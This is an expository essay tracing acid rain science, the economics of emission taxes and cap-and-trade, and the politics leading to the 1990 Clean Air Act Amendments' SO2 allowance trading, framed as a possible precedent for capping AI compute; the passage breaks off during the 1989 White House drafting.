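# Acid Rain, the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments and Market-Based Remedies for AI Risk

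## Acid rain, pollution rules and tradable permits

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 are a US law that aimed, among other things, to halve power plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide. Sulfur dioxide (SO2), a gas released by burning coal and oil, is the main cause of acid rain. After a decade of failing to agree on acid rain, a Democratic Congress passed the law with large majorities of both parties, and President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed it. The law took a new approach, limiting total emissions and letting companies buy and sell the right to emit.

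Many people credit that market design for the law's passage through Congress and its success afterwards. Stavins (2001), in *Lessons From the American Experiment With Market-Based Environmental Policies*, wrote that in little more than a decade using markets to protect the environment had gone "from being politically anathema to politically correct". Robert Stavins had himself directed Project 88, a study that a senator from each party had launched to recommend such markets to the incoming president.

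People who want laws on the risks of artificial intelligence now ask whether the 1990 amendments' approach to acid rain would work again. They are mostly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some would cap compute, the number of operations used to train or run a model, and let companies trade shares of the cap. Whether the acid rain precedent applies to AI depends partly on what sort of pollutant sulfur dioxide (SO2) is and on what a tradable permit does.

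### From the smokestack to the lake

Coal contains sulfur, which leaves the smokestack as sulfur dioxide (SO2). Power plants, cars and trucks also give off nitrogen oxides. In the air, both gases react with water, oxygen and other chemicals to form sulfuric and nitric acid. Some of the acid comes down in rain, snow or fog. The rest settles as dry particles and gases, which the next rain washes into soil and streams. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *What is Acid Rain?*, ordinary rain is slightly acidic because carbon dioxide dissolves in it. Its pH is about 5.6, on a scale where 7 is neutral and lower numbers mean more acid. Acid rain usually has a pH between 4.2 and 4.4, which makes it roughly 16 to 25 times as acidic as ordinary rain because the scale is logarithmic.

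Sulfur pollution can travel hundreds of kilometers before it falls. *Acid Rain and Transported Air Pollutants* (1984), a report to Congress by its Office of Technology Assessment, traced the sulfur that fell on the eastern United States. About a third came from sources more than 500 kilometers away, a third from 200 to 500 kilometers away, and a third from closer by. Most of the sulfur that fell on the Midwest came from within 300 kilometers, while sulfur reaching New England had typically travelled 500 to 1,000. Winds in the East blow mainly from west to east and from south to north, and the largest concentration of uncontrolled coal plants was in the Ohio River valley. The most acidic rain fell about a day's travel downwind of those plants, according to the Cato Institute's *Acid Rain*.

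Utilities had made the problem worse by complying with earlier rules on local air quality. According to Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, they built more than 400 tall stacks to keep the air near their plants clean, and the stacks sent the gas high enough to come down elsewhere. (Schmalensee also took part in the events of 1990, as a member of Bush's Council of Economic Advisers.) When one state paid for cleaner plants, the fish that recovered would often be in another.

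The clearest evidence of harm came from lakes and streams. Deep soil can neutralize a lot of acid before it reaches the water, but thin soil over hard rock cannot, and many lakes in the Adirondack Mountains of New York are surrounded by thin soil. When a lake becomes more acidic than about pH 5, many fish species die. As Driscoll, Lawrence and colleagues (2001) explain in *Acid Rain Revisited*, aluminum causes many of these deaths. Acid frees the metal from the soil, and in the water it upsets the salt balance of the fish, whose blood thickens until the heart fails. Surveys of 1,469 Adirondack lakes in 1984 and 1987 found 346 without fish, and those lakes were more acidic and held more aluminum than the others. Some lakes are naturally acidic, so power plants do not account for every lake without fish. Driscoll and colleagues report that in a separate survey of the Northeast, acid deposition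 was the cause in 83 percent of the affected lakes. Some of the damage has since reversed. Baldigo, George and Lawrence (2025), in *Fish-assemblage and water-quality recovery with declining acidic deposition in Adirondack mountain streams*, found that brook trout had spread from 20 stream sites in 1979–1984 to 33 in 2014–2021.

About 15 percent of New England lakes showed lasting or occasional acidification, and people also worried about the forests. Acid rain and mist leach calcium from the needles of red spruce, making them freeze more easily. More than half of the large red spruce in Vermont's Green Mountains died between the 1960s and the end of the century. Canada was also downwind and had no say over American power plants. *Unfinished Business*, from the advocacy group Clean Air Task Force, forecast that even after the 1990 cuts, nearly 100,000 Canadian lakes would be damaged and Atlantic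 salmon would keep declining in Nova Scotia.

The severity of the damage remained in dispute right up to the vote. A federal research program spent ten years and $500 million studying it, but readers drew different conclusions from the findings. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *No Pap* (1990), stressed that only 4 percent of the sampled lakes were acidic and that there was no evidence of harm to crops, but acknowledged that pollution caused most of the acidification. Maine's Bangor Daily News, citing the program's final draft, reported that hundreds of lakes and streams needed pollution controls to recover. Both accounts can be true because a small share of a very large number of lakes can still amount to hundreds. In 1984, the Office of Technology Assessment had doubted that more research would settle the matter soon, because much of the dispute was about how much a lake is worth and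 who should pay.

The same office estimated that sulfates and other fine particles might be causing about 50,000 premature deaths a year in the United States and Canada, but it thought nobody could yet confirm or disprove that figure. Schmalensee and Stavins later called the law's large health benefits "completely unanticipated". That seems too strong, although Congress did act mainly to protect lakes and forests.

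### Rules, taxes and caps

A power company pays for its coal and workers, but not for the damage when its emissions cause acid rain that kills trout in another state. Economists call this damage an external cost, and pollution policy is meant to make the polluter take account of it.

The traditional American approach to regulating pollution sets an emission rate or a technology for each source. Economists call this command-and-control. Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* that the label is somewhat pejorative, with its suggestion of Soviet planning. A technology standard might require every plant to install a scrubber, which removes SO2 from exhaust gas. A rate standard might allow a set number of pounds of SO2 per unit of fuel. Neither limits total emissions, because a plant that runs longer emits more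 at the same rate. Both also leave the cost uncertain.

Economists object to the cost of uniform rules. Plants differ in age, design and fuel, so a uniform rule makes some owners pay far more per ton than others. Stavins cites a survey of eight studies that compared the actual cost of air pollution rules with the cheapest way of getting the same result. The ratio ran from 1.07 for sulfate in the Los Angeles area to 22 for hydrocarbons at DuPont's US plants. The waste can therefore be trivial or huge, and the trivial case was a sulfur pollutant. A regulator could in principle avoid the waste by writing a separate standard for each plant, but this would require detailed knowledge of each plant's costs, which governments do not have. Uniform rules also give firms little reason to do better than the standard, because a firm that finds a cleaner process may only get a tighter limit.

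The alternative is a market-based instrument, which puts a price on the harm and lets the firm choose how to reduce it. One version is a tax on each ton of emissions, an idea that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. The firm cuts emissions for as long as cutting another ton costs less than the tax, and pays the tax on the rest. The government sets the price but can't be sure in advance how much pollution will result.

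Under cap-and-trade, the government caps total emissions for the year and issues permits that add up to the cap, and the market sets the permits' price. The 1990 law calls these permits allowances, and each one covers a ton of SO2 in a given year or any later year. The government may give them away or auction them. At the end of the year, every plant owner must surrender enough allowances to cover its emissions or pay a penalty. Owners who are short can cut emissions or buy allowances, and those with a surplus can sell it or bank it for later years. The system requires reliable measurement. Stavins found that market-based policies did not work where monitoring or enforcement was weak.

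### Two plants

Suppose that plants A and B each emit 10,000 tons a year and the government wants to cut the total from 20,000 tons to 10,000. Cutting a ton costs $100 at plant A and $500 at plant B, perhaps because B is older.

A uniform rule makes each plant cut 5,000 tons. That costs A $500,000 and B $2.5 million, or $3 million in all. Under cap-and-trade the government might instead give each plant 5,000 allowances. B would rather buy allowances than cut at $500 a ton, and A would gladly cut more than its share at $100 if somebody paid for it. Any price between $100 and $500 suits both. Say they settle on $300:

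- Plant A cuts all 10,000 tons for $1 million and sells its 5,000 allowances for $1.5 million. It comes out $500,000 ahead, where the uniform rule would have cost it $500,000.
- Plant B cuts nothing and pays A $1.5 million, which is $1 million less than it would have spent on its own cleanup.

Total emissions are still 10,000 tons, but the cleanup now costs $1 million instead of $3 million. The $1.5 million that one plant pays the other is a transfer, not a cost to society. Tietenberg (2003) describes permits as going to whoever values them most, with both sides gaining from the trade. At real plants, the cost per ton rises as more is removed, so trading continues until the next ton costs about the same to remove at every plant.

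A tax of $300 a ton would produce the same cleanup as the cap. A would cut all its emissions, and B would go on emitting and pay the government $3 million. The two policies differ when the regulator misjudges the cost of cleanup. If A's true cost is $350 a ton, neither plant cuts anything under the tax, and emissions stay at 20,000 tons. Under the cap, emissions still halve, but the cleanup costs $3.5 million. A legislator who cares most about the lake will prefer to risk higher costs under the cap, while one who cares most about electricity bills may well prefer to risk higher emissions under the tax.

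### Who gets the allowances

The government does not have to split the allowances evenly. It could give all 10,000 to one plant, with these results at a price of $300:

| Starting allowances | Plant A | Plant B | Total cost with trading | Total cost if the plants cannot trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to B | pays $1 million | pays nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5,000 each | gains $0.5 million | pays $1.5 million | $1 million | $3 million |
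| All to A | gains $2 million | pays $3 million | $1 million | $5 million |

The starting allocation moves millions of dollars between the owners. With trading, though, A always does the cutting, and the total cost never changes.

The reasoning comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which uses the example of a rancher whose cattle stray into a farmer's field. A third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, adding the steer costs an extra $3. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and a rancher who adds the steer anyway gives up that money. Either way, the steer has to be worth the extra $3, so liability affects who is richer but not the size of the herd.

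Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, extended the idea to pollution permits. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already shown that markets could in theory correct external harms, but each of his markets had only one polluter and one victim, so neither faced competition. Permits that any plant can sell to any other avoid that problem. William Baumol and Wallace Oates had proved a year earlier that a uniform tax reaches a given target at least cost, and Montgomery proved the same for permits, according to the history *Efficiency without Optimality*. Neither proof helps a government decide how much pollution to allow.

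This result is useful to politicians. Hahn and Stavins (2012) call it the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*. The government can set the cap and then let the legislature "construct a constituency in support of the program" by giving allowances to various interests, without increasing pollution or total cost. Under an ordinary rule, a favor to one company is usually an exemption or a delay, which increases pollution unless someone else cuts further.

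The property holds only under certain conditions. Coase assumed that bargaining costs nothing. If finding a partner, agreeing on a price or getting official approval is expensive enough, some trades will not happen, and the last column of the table shows how much the starting allocation then matters. The market must also be competitive, and VoxEU's *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians* gives market power as an obvious way for the property to fail. The market in the two-plant example is not competitive, because A is the only seller and could hold out for nearly $500. Owners must also want to minimize their costs, which was not a safe assumption for American electric utilities. State regulators controlled what utilities could charge, and Chan and colleagues found that this distorted how some of them used the market. Location matters too. A national market treats a ton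 from Ohio the same as a ton from Florida, though they do different amounts of harm to an Adirondack lake, so the cheapest way to cut tons is not always the cheapest way to protect the lake.

A government that gives allowances away also forgoes auction revenue it could use to lower taxes that discourage work and investment. The two-plant arithmetic leaves out this cost. Stavins cites an estimate that SO2 trading would have cost 25 percent less if the government had auctioned the allowances and used the revenue to cut such taxes.

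## 1970 to 1988: federal sulfur rules and a decade of failed acid rain bills

Congress first gave the federal government a serious role in controlling air pollution through the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Senate passed it unanimously, and only one member of the House voted against it, as Schmalensee and Stavins (2019) report in *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act*. The sulfur rules that followed made acid rain harder to address later because they dealt with the air around each power plant and were far stricter for new plants than for old ones.

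### Clean local air and old plants

Under the 1970 act, the EPA set maximum concentrations of SO2 for the air people breathe, and each state had to write a plan for meeting them. The states decided how much to demand of the plants they already had. For new coal plants the EPA set a single national limit, which took effect in 1971: 1.2 pounds of SO2 per million Btu of fuel burned. (A Btu is a unit of heat, and a million of them is roughly the heat in 100 pounds of coal.)

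Stricter rules for new plants made some sense because designing a plant around pollution controls usually costs less than fitting them to an old one. But the rules also gave utilities a reason to keep old plants. The economist Robert Crandall of the Brookings Institution wrote in *An Acid Test for Congress?* (1984) that many Midwestern plants emitted four or five times as much as a new plant of the same size could. In 1985, generating units that did not meet the 1971 limit still produced 83 percent of power plants' SO2, according to Joskow and Schmalensee (1998) in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*. (Paul Joskow, like Schmalensee, had a role in the later program. He served on the committee that advised the EPA on its regulations.) Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke found that utilities kept coal plants running decades longer than legislators had expected, according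 to *A Law's Tragic Flaw*, NYU Law's description of their book.

The local standards also led utilities to disperse their sulfur dioxide from tall smokestacks, and some states required them to. Joskow and Schmalensee explain that tall stacks both move the pollution elsewhere and increase the total amount of acid that falls, because the gas stays in the air longer and more of it turns into sulfates and sulfuric acid.

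Environmental groups challenged the practice in court and partly won. A federal appeals court held that states could rely on dispersion only if their emission limits would meet the standard without it, or if such limits were infeasible and the state had already required the greatest reduction achievable. According to *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers* in the Environmental Law Reporter, this narrowed the argument to whether scrubbers worked. In 1977 Congress sharply limited the use of tall stacks to comply with the law.

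The 1970 act served its own purpose fairly well. According to the Cato Institute, national SO2 emissions peaked in 1972 and then fell by about 25 percent while coal use rose by about 40 percent. Most of the remaining emissions came from old plants, many of them upwind of the Northeast.

### The scrubber rule of 1977

Congress amended the act in 1977, by a voice vote in the Senate and by 273 to 109 in the House. Acid rain was still not an issue. The sulfur provision required new coal plants to remove a percentage of the sulfur in their fuel, however little it contained. The EPA's final rule, issued in 1979, kept the limit of 1.2 pounds of SO2 per million Btu. It also required new plants to remove 90 percent of their potential SO2, or 70 percent if that brought emissions below 0.6 pounds per million Btu. In practice, both options required a scrubber.

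Suppose a new plant in the West burns local coal that would give off 1 pound of SO2 per million Btu, and a new plant in Ohio burns local coal that would give off 6 pounds. Under the 1971 limit, the Western plant would have needed no scrubber, and the Ohio plant could have either scrubbed its local coal or brought in cleaner coal. Under the new rule, the Western plant must remove 70 percent of its SO2, from 1 pound to 0.3, and the Ohio plant must remove 90 percent, from 6 pounds to 0.6. Both plants have to buy scrubbers, and because the Ohio plant needs one whatever it burns, it has little reason to pay for shipping Western coal.

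So the miners and owners of high-sulfur coal kept their customers. Most utilities in the Midwest and Northeast also benefited, because their old plants stayed lightly controlled and slow growth meant they needed few new ones. The provision mainly hurt fast-growing Western states, which had to pay to clean coal that was already fairly clean. A 1978 EPA study estimated that it would raise electricity rates by as much as 11 percent in the Southwest but only 0.3 percent in the industrial Midwest.

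Crandall described the supporters as a coalition of high-sulfur coal producers, defenders of declining industries and environmentalists. The industrial states wanted to keep factories from leaving for the South and West, and strict rules for new plants helped. Environmentalists liked the certainty, since a utility "cannot fake the installation of a $200 million piece of hardware". Crandall thought they had made a bad bargain, because scrubbers often broke down and nobody monitored the smokestacks continuously. President Carter's energy plan also called for power plants to switch from oil to coal, and in July 1977 the EPA presented scrubbers as the best way to protect public health from the extra pollution.

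The best-known attack on the rule was *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, whose subtitle calls the result "a Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers". In their account, congressional staff wrote much of the scrubber provision while legislators were occupied with other parts of the bill, and the wording was so confused that the EPA had to decide what it meant. They argued that the rule cost far more than necessary and might even make the air dirtier, because expensive new plants gave utilities another reason to keep the old ones.

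Lowell Smith, an EPA official, and Russell Randle, a former one, disputed much of this in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981). They said that Ackerman and Hassler had mostly criticized the EPA's 1978 proposal, which would have required 90 percent removal everywhere. The agency projected that the proposal would increase Midwestern emissions by 171,000 tons a year by 1995, compared with the 1971 limit. Under the more flexible final rule, Midwestern emissions would fall by 186,000 tons and national emissions by 14 percent. The Midwestern reduction depended on a new and cheaper kind of scrubber working as well as the EPA hoped.

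Smith and Randle had a good point about the final rule, but the rule applied only to new or modified plants and did little about the old ones, which produced most of the sulfur. It also gave Western states a grievance that they raised in every later debate about scrubbers.

### The map of the dispute

Acid rain became a political issue only after 1977. Environmental groups and Northeastern states pressed for controls, but Joskow and Schmalensee give particular weight to objections from Canada. The United States and Canada had agreed on a Memorandum of Intent on Transboundary Air Pollution, and by February 1981 they had an interim report on how pollution moved through the atmosphere. These efforts did not lead to controls on American plants. In March 1986 Congressional Quarterly reported that President Reagan was changing course and would give acid rain attention, but no law followed.

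Americans were nearly as divided by geography as the two countries were. These figures from Joskow and Schmalensee show power plants' annual SO2 emissions in the mid-1980s:

| State | Pounds per resident | Total (thousand tons) |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 1,030 | 963 |
| Indiana | 551 | 1,520 |
| Kentucky | 439 | 807 |
| Ohio | 426 | 2,303 |
| New York | 45 | 397 |
| Maine | 21 | 12 |
| Vermont | 0.6 | 0.2 |
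| California | 0.5 | 7 |

Ohio's plants emitted nearly six times as much as New York's. The states with the highest emissions per resident mostly had old plants, little growth since 1970 and high-sulfur coal nearby. Wyoming was an exception. It burned low-sulfur coal and emitted only 127,000 tons, but it had so few residents that this came to 548 pounds per person.

Party explains much less of the split. Robert Stafford, the Vermont Republican who chaired the Senate's environment committee, wrote one of the main acid rain bills, while some of the most effective opponents were Democrats from Michigan and West Virginia.

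### Who would cut and who would pay

Western and Northeastern members of Congress introduced many acid rain bills during the 1980s. Most would have cut annual SO2 emissions by 6 to 12 million tons from the 1980 level, starting with the dirtiest plants. The bills often used some version of the 1.2-pound limit that already applied to new plants.

Crandall compared two of the bills in 1984. One, Stafford's Senate bill, would have cut emissions by about 1.5 million tons by making polluters comply with existing state plans, and by another 8 million tons by 1995. Governors could negotiate how to divide the larger cut among their states. If they could not agree, a formula would assign the largest cuts to states whose utilities emitted the most above 1.5 pounds per million Btu. The bill would have cost about $5 billion a year, with each utility's customers paying for that utility's cuts.

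The House bill, from Democrats Henry Waxman of California and Gerry Sikorski of Minnesota, would have cut 10 million tons and required scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants. A tax of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour on non-nuclear electricity in 48 states would have covered 90 percent of the cost of the scrubbers, and any remaining revenue would have gone toward the other cuts.

Some of these bills were more flexible than ordinary command-and-control rules because they set a limit for each state and let the state decide which plants would cut emissions. If the two plants in the earlier example were in the same state, the state could have had the plant with lower costs do all the cutting, saving the same $2 million as trading did. This would not work for plants in different states, and state officials would need to know which plant could cut more cheaply. Still, Congress had flexible proposals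 before it for years and passed none of them.

The difficulty was that every way of lowering the cost for one region raised it for another:

- If utilities could switch to low-sulfur coal, the cuts would be cheaper but miners would lose their jobs. A consulting firm estimated that the Senate bill would cost Ohio, Indiana and Illinois 55 percent of their future coal production.
- If utilities had to install scrubbers, more of those mines would stay open but electricity would cost more. Under the House bill, rates in some states would have risen by more than 10 percent without the national tax. Even with it, Ohio and Kentucky faced increases averaging 8 to 10 percent.
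- If everyone paid an electricity tax, the Midwest's bills would be lower. But Westerners would be paying to clean up Midwestern plants for the benefit of Northeastern lakes, after already paying for scrubbers of their own.

Eight Midwestern states would have made more than half the cuts under either bill, reducing their own emissions by about two-thirds. Legislators from these states had reason to doubt that the cuts were assigned according to the damage each state caused. Crandall found no statistically significant relationship between how much a state had to cut and how close it was to the threatened lakes. States with members on the Senate committee got easier terms in the Senate bill. The House bill failed in a subcommittee in May 1984, when a congressman from Ohio cast the deciding vote.

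Sponsors tried again in 1986 with a bill that would have cut emissions by 10 million tons by 1997 and raised about $1 billion a year through a national electricity fee. "Without a doubt, the acid rain train is leaving the station," Sikorski told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Bipartisan Acid Rain Control Bill Introduced in House*. The bill had 150 co-sponsors from both parties, but it did not become law either.

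In 1987 Senator George Mitchell, a Democrat from Maine, put acid rain into a bill that also covered smog and toxic chemicals. A congressional lawyer complained to the Los Angeles Times, in *Lawmakers Push to Beef Up Clean Air Act*, that including "everything but the kitchen sink" had "multiplied its enemies". Waxman kept acid rain in a separate bill, but neither bill had become law when Congress adjourned in 1988.

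### The men who could say no

A regional minority can hold up a bill for years if its members hold key posts in Congress. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, became chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 1981. He blocked every bill to amend the Clean Air Act, including those on acid rain, because any such bill would probably tighten the limits on car exhaust. Since his main concern was cars, a better plan for power plants would not have removed his objection.

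The main obstacle in the Senate was Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democratic leader. His state had the highest emissions per resident in the country and sold high-sulfur coal to other states, so it stood to lose from both the cost of cutting its own emissions and lower coal sales. Joskow and Schmalensee credit Byrd, as majority leader, with blocking acid rain legislation, but this cannot fully explain the failures because Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1986. Chan and colleagues add that the environment committee tended to approve bills that were too far from the center to survive a filibuster.

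The third obstacle was President Reagan, who opposed environmental regulation in general. Unlike Dingell and Byrd, he had no home-state industry to protect. Of the three, his opposition looks most like the ideological kind that a market-based instrument might soften.

States and environmental groups also filed lawsuits. The Clean Air Act's provision on pollution that crossed state lines left enforcement to the EPA, which did little. According to the legal chapter *Acid Rain Controls*, the failure of these lawsuits convinced environmentalists that they needed a new law.

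Meanwhile, the government was paying for the ten-year research program that Congress had authorized in 1980, which became the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP). Joskow and Schmalensee put its spending at about $600 million by the end of 1990, more than the $500 million given in some accounts. They found that its work had no visible effect on the 1990 debates. Their explanations include that NAPAP concentrated on good science instead of the questions legislators had to answer, and that environmentalists did not support it.

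NAPAP may have had more influence before it finished than after. *Acid Rain Controls* notes that legislation waited for the study through most of the decade, which gave opponents a respectable reason for delay. The uncertainty was mostly about the damage. By 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment could forecast with reasonable accuracy what each bill would cost and who would pay, so Midwestern legislators knew what they would have to give up.

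Crandall concluded in 1984 that the coalition of the 1970s could not reunite to clean up the Midwest, and saw no sign of another that could replace it. His forecast was reasonable and held for the rest of Reagan's presidency, but the opponents were losing ground. Eastern coal mines employed about 202,000 miners in 1980 and 115,000 in 1990. The share of Americans who told pollsters that environmental improvements must continue "regardless of cost" rose from 45 percent in 1981 to 80 percent in 1989. In November 1988, Senate Democrats chose Mitchell to replace Byrd as majority leader.

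## 1988 and 1989: how emissions trading became the White House proposal

George H. W. Bush won the presidency in the same month that Mitchell won the Senate leadership. Bush had promised during the campaign to cut sulfur dioxide, and some people around him wanted to do it by letting utilities trade the right to emit. Economists had proposed such trading in the 1960s, and the EPA had been testing limited versions since 1974.

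### Crocker, Dales and the EPA's experiments

The American economist Thomas Crocker suggested tradable rights for air pollution in 1966, and the Canadian economist John Dales proposed a market for water pollution in 1968. Both favored auctioning the rights (Gorman and Solomon, 2002, *The Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading*). Dales's scheme was a simple form of cap-and-trade. He distrusted attempts to calculate the ideal amount of pollution, so he accepted a level chosen through politics (Berta, 2021, *A note on the early history of emission trading*).

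Economists usually trace emissions trading to Coase's example of a rancher and a farmer. In *The Poverty of Theory*, Boyd (2021), a legal scholar and critic of emissions trading, finds little basis for this. Crocker did not cite Coase, and Dales's book mentions him only under further reading. Boyd thinks advocates of trading added the connection later because it strengthened their case. Coase had written about neighbors bargaining over a harm, with no government limit on the total. Dales proposed using the market only to decide who would make a reduction that the government had already ordered.

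The EPA adopted trading for a more practical reason. Many cities missed the Clean Air Act's 1975 deadline for clean air, and a new factory in one of them would make the air worse. Regulators did not want to ban new factories, so in 1976 the agency's San Francisco office began to allow them if the company got existing sources in the area to cut more pollution than the new factory would add. When a company wanted to build a refinery in Virginia, EPA officials suggested that it pay a competing refinery to clean up, an idea the company's president thought was absurd.

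The agency ended up with four trading programs. Hahn and Hester (1987), in *The Market for Bads*, estimated their use and savings through 1985. (Robert Hahn was an economist on the staff of the Council of Economic Advisers, where he later supported SO2 trading.)

| Program | Began | What a firm could do | Trades | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netting | 1974 | Avoid the strict limits on a new source by cutting emissions elsewhere in the plant | 8,000 | $4 billion |
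| Offsets | 1976 | Build in a polluted area by obtaining a larger cut there | 1,000–2,000 | not estimated |
| Bubbles | 1979 | Meet one combined limit for several sources in a plant | 132 | $435 million |
| Banking | 1979 | Save credits for later use | 100 | very small |

Nearly all the savings came from trades within a single firm. To sell a credit, a firm had to show that it had cut emissions below its permitted level and get regulators to approve the trade. Many states lacked reliable emissions records, and states sometimes confiscated part of a banked credit under their rules. Firms therefore could not be sure how much credit they owned or whether a buyer would be able to use it.

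Environmental groups distrusted these programs for their own reasons. Gorman and Solomon cite an analysis that found netting had added 173,000 pounds of hydrocarbons a day to Southern California's air between 1976 and 1986. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a leading environmental group, took its fight against the bubble policy to the Supreme Court and lost in 1984.

### Trading lead

The regulation of lead in gasoline was a more encouraging precedent. Refiners had added lead since the 1920s to raise gasoline's octane rating, but lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers began installing in the mid-1970s. The EPA limited the average amount of lead per gallon and lowered the limits in steps. Small refineries got easier terms, but by 1982 few of them had bought the equipment they would need once those terms expired, and extending the terms would have rewarded them for waiting.

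Instead, the EPA let refineries average their lead with one another. Suppose the limit was 1 gram per gallon and two refineries each made a million gallons. If one used 0.6 grams per gallon, it could sell the other the right to use 1.4. From 1985 until the program ended in 1987, refiners could also bank credits. Gorman and Solomon report that more than half of all refineries took part at the peak, trading 15 percent of the lead rights and banking 35 percent. Stavins, writing in Grist, put the savings at about $250 million a year.

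Lead was easier to trade than factory emissions because it was easier to count. The EPA could compare refiners' reports with the records of the few companies that made the lead additive. Several refiners still cheated by exaggerating their gasoline sales, which increased the amount of lead they were allowed, and one company received a $40 million fine in 1986. The limit applied to each gallon, so the program did not fix the total amount of lead. The White House's first draft on acid rain also failed to fix total emissions.

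### Gray, the Environmental Defense Fund and Project 88

C. Boyden Gray, counsel to Vice President Bush, worked on the lead phaseout and was interested in pollution trading well before the 1988 election. Smithsonian magazine's *The Political History of Cap and Trade* describes a hike in Maine in the 1980s on which Gray explained the idea to a friend, who "thought he was smoking dope".

Gray found allies at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). Scientists founded EDF in 1967, and it became known for suing to stop the use of the pesticide DDT. Unlike most environmental groups, it hired economists. Its president, Fred Krupp, remembers the leader of another group calling economics "an advanced form of brain disease". In 1986 Krupp wrote in the Wall Street Journal that environmentalists should work more closely with business. Gray phoned him the same day and invited him to lunch at the White House.

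This comes from *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air*, a case study by McCauley, Barron and Coleman. It relies heavily on interviews with participants, and its publisher produced it in partnership with two Heinz family foundations. The study also reports that Gray used acid rain talks with Canada to have the White House budget office study SO2 trading. During those deliberations, Gray often met with EDF economist Dan Dudek and EDF lawyer Joe Goffman.

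Project 88 began separately, though with some of the same people. In May 1988 Senator Tim Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, was walking in New York with his wife Wren, Teresa Heinz and David Roe of EDF. Both women sat on EDF's board. They complained that neither presidential candidate had much reason to discuss the environment. Teresa Heinz's husband, Senator John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, joined them for coffee, and the two senators decided to produce a report that both campaigns would have to answer. They raised $100,000 from foundations in a day. By mid-June they had hired Stavins, a former EDF economist who had just earned a doctorate at Harvard.

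Stavins had a first draft by August 10. It applied market incentives to problems ranging from garbage to global warming, and Thomas Tietenberg supplied the paper on acid rain. Heinz noticed that the list of reviewers included nobody from the private sector and added companies such as DuPont and Monsanto. The senators' aides then checked the draft for political problems. Russ Shay, an aide to Wirth, recalled that economists care about net gains and losses, while politicians care about "who wins and who loses". Heinz risked a lot politically because the report encouraged a shift to low-sulfur coal from the West, while his state, Pennsylvania, mined high-sulfur coal and the United Mine Workers had just endorsed him.

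Wirth and Heinz released the draft on October 5. As an attempt to shape the campaign it failed, as McCauley and colleagues acknowledge. It became useful after the election. A lawyer active in Bush's campaign had read about it in the New York Times and asked Stavins for a copy, and Heinz pressed it on the incoming administration. Chan and colleagues report that before the inauguration, Gray brought Stavins, Krupp and members of EDF's staff to the White House. (Stavins is a coauthor of that account, and Krupp and Gray took part in the workshop behind it.)

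Gray already knew about trading, so Project 88 probably did more to persuade others than to persuade him. Roger Porter, who led the White House work on the bill, pointed skeptical Democrats to the report, which a senator from their own party had sponsored. "It gave people some cover," Porter said. Gray's deputy John Schmitz took a copy to meetings with the EPA. The endorsements were less independent than they may have looked, because EDF had supplied Project 88's director, EDF's chief economist had contributed a paper, and the wives of both sponsors were on EDF's board.

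### Bush's campaign promise

On August 31, 1988, Bush said on the shore of Lake Erie that the "time for study" of acid rain had ended, and he promised to cut SO2 emissions by "millions of tons" on a clear timetable. Stavins sent the senators the second draft of Project 88 that same day, five weeks before the report's release, so the report cannot have prompted the promise.

Bush had electoral reasons to make it. He had trailed the Democratic candidate, Michael Dukakis, in the polls all summer, and his campaign wanted to show swing voters that he was different from Reagan. Robert Grady, his chief speechwriter, told McCauley and colleagues that the election came down to six states that had become heavily suburban. In New Jersey, Grady planned "to get to the left on the environment". Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, had applied to dump his state's garbage off the New Jersey coast, and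 Bush went to a New Jersey beach to remind voters of this. He also toured the polluted Boston Harbor by boat with reporters.

Democrats found Bush's promise hard to believe. As vice president, he had led a task force that recommended loosening many environmental rules, and the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gave him a D. Gray replied that Bush had opposed Reagan over acid rain. Whatever Bush believed privately, he had made the promise publicly, and his administration would have lost support among suburban voters if it had broken it.

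Bush and Project 88 had both left the size of the cut open. When Heinz went to see Gray in January 1989, his staff called this "the really hard part" in a briefing memo and asked whether the goal should be 4 million tons or 10 million.

### Designing the proposal

Porter's working group, which rarely had more than 15 people, met through the spring of 1989. Besides Gray and Grady, it included William Reilly, the new head of the EPA. Bush wanted market incentives in the bill, and the cost estimates favored them. In March, the consulting firm ICF estimated in work for the EPA that cutting 9 million tons would cost $6 billion to $7 billion a year by command-and-control, but $3.3 billion with even very limited trading.

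The group still had to persuade parts of the EPA. Schmitz recalled that some officials had a map of the big Midwestern plants and already knew which equipment they wanted on each. They judged trading by whether it would lead utilities to install that equipment. Gray and Schmitz wanted to let the utilities choose. Krupp thought officials were also reluctant to give up the power to pick technologies, because that power made them important to industry. A more charitable explanation is that the agency's own trading experiments had been disappointing.

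Letting utilities choose how to cut emissions also settled much of the old argument over coal, because many would buy low-sulfur coal when it was cheaper than a scrubber. Goffman later suggested that the White House had deliberately sided with the low-sulfur states, which had more votes in Congress, and made trading the most prominent part of that strategy. Grady remembered it much the same way. On this account, trading attracted support partly because western states could see that they would win the argument over coal.

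#### A limit on the total

The first White House wording limited the rate of emissions, and only at the dirtiest plants, but did not cap total emissions. Nancy Kete, who managed the acid rain program at the EPA, told Smithsonian magazine that she realized "we had been talking past each other for months". EDF's staff, who had been helping with the bill, told the White House that there would be no deal without a cap.

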